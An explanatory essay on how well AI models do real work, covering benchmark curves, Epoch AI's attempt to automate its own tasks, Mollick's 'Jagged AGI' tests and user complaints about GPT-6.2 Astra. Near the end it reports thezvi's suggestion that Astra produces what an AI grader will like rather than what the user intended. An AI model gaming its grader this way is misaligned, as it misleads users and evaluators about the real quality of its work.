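The curve fits quite well. With 240 projects, a score of about 21% has a standard error of 2.6 points, and the curve is uncertain too, so misses of about 4 points are unsurprising. The slope is between those of WeirdML (0.08) and ARC-AGI (0.21), two benchmarks already in the index. Fable 5.2's large lead is therefore compatible with a single scale, because the model is close to the steep middle of the curve.

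This is still a weak test. Only three results could have deviated from the curve, and GPT-5's came from the earlier, less generous test conditions. Testing GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly ties with Fable 5.2 on the ECI, would be more informative. The curve predicts that a client would accept about 41% of the model's projects, and a score of 25% would be hard to reconcile with a single scale.

The curve's shape also helps explain why users can disagree about whether a new model is better. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi judges that Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. With the same slope as above, the two models would succeed on 99% and 97% of tasks at a difficulty of 145, and few users would notice the difference.

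Models with equal ECI values provide stronger evidence against relying on one number. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 both have an ECI of 169 and score almost the same on the RLI, but Opus is 231 Elo points ahead on AA-Briefcase, enough to win about 79% of direct comparisons. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Astra leads by 68.1% to 58.7%. No curve based on the ECI alone can predict either gap, because it must give both models the same score on any given test. The index seems to be a fair guide to how much a new generation of models will improve at work in general, but a poor one for choosing between two leading models for a particular job.

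### Epoch AI tries to automate its own jobs

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026, its senior researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over some of his tasks to AI, which failed at all of them. In a larger trial in October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

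Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each earning an average of 65% of the points on Epoch's list of requirements, but neither could reliably meet the standard Epoch expects of its staff. The best models did well at coding and data analysis, where the assignment was clear, but worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. In November, Hong (2026) reported on another six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six, including the two that lead the ECI, met the employee standard.

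A research report that scores 65% in the trial can still be far from successful. It has about two-thirds of what it needs, but a wrong interpretation may undermine the rest, and an editor might need as long to find and fix the problem as to write a new report. Similarly, in the RLI, Fable 5's ring was much improved but still unacceptable.

The trial had only 11 tasks, so one success or failure changes the score by 9 percentage points. Epoch's standards for its publications may also be higher than most employers'. The rules were strict, allowing one attempt and no questions, while a new employee can usually ask questions and revise a first draft. It would be useful to know how new employees would do under the same rules. But the pattern agrees with the other evidence. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out where to find data and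 how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's effects on the economy. Benchmarks often compare new models with old ones instead of with people. They favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test. Even GDPval and the RLI provide all the necessary information at the start and exclude work with colleagues. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that high scores on these two tests will lead people to delegate more tasks to AI and spend more of their time planning and checking, before AI can take over whole jobs.

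### From the jagged frontier to "Jagged AGI"

A 2023 experiment popularised the idea that AI's abilities at work have a jagged edge. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic assignments and let some of them use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new product, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better work than those without it. On another task, which involved combining spreadsheet figures with interviews to advise a company, the consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The tasks looked similarly hard, so the consultants couldn't easily tell when to trust GPT-4.

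Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship at Wharton and one of the researchers, described Claude Fable 5.2 as "Jagged AGI" in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, in November 2026. He used artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a narrow sense, to mean an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. He thought Fable 5.2 almost met that standard, and that its remaining gaps were no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts.

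Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to find an unsolved problem in research on entrepreneurship, choose its methods in advance, and write a paper. The paper reported that when Colorado cut its fee for registering a company from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17%, without a comparable rise in several later measures of business activity. Mollick judged the paper better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it was 182 pages long, because the model added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. The model also hadn't properly registered its methods in advance, although he had asked it to.

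Mollick also asked the model for an enjoyable website based on a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. He wasn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions.

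Mollick chose the tasks and judged the results himself, and no expert did the same tasks for comparison, so his account is more useful for describing the gaps than for measuring them. The RLI provides broader evidence of jaggedness. The Center for AI Safety found that a model's chance of success did not fall as projects took people longer. The models of mid-2026 could not do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a fast-moving game, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours. METR's time horizon, which relies on longer tasks being harder, therefore fits the RLI poorly. On GDPval, however, win rates were lower on longer tasks, so the link between length and difficulty depends on the kind of work.

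GPT-6.2 Astra has a particularly wide gap between its scores and its users' opinions. It scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3's puzzles, and OpenAI reports that it passed Harvey LAB-AA's legal assignments at more than twice the rate of Fable 5.2, for about a sixth of the cost. But according to the newsletter thezvi, it solves extremely hard problems and has great difficulty working out what the user wants. At Every, a company of about 30 people, nobody who tried it switched back to it, and the team found it often stopped too soon on large coding jobs. Other users were delighted, including one who had spent two months on a mathematics project with Opus 5.5 before Astra finished it.

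These opinions come from people who chose to comment, so they can't show how common the problem is. They don't contradict the scores, though, because every assignment in Harvey LAB-AA comes with a detailed brief, and a model can do very well without guessing what the user wants. Several users reported good results when another AI model gave Astra narrow assignments and checked its work, which also removes most of the guessing. thezvi adds that Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will like, even when this differs from what the user intended. If so, a benchmark with an AI grader could reward the behaviour that users complain about.

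Researchers could measure the problem by giving Astra and Fable 5.2 the same assignments twice, once with a full brief and once with the short, vague request a busy manager would send. If Astra did better than Fable 5.2 with the full briefs but worse with the vague requests, an employer could not use a single score to choose between them without also considering how clearly its staff write their requests.
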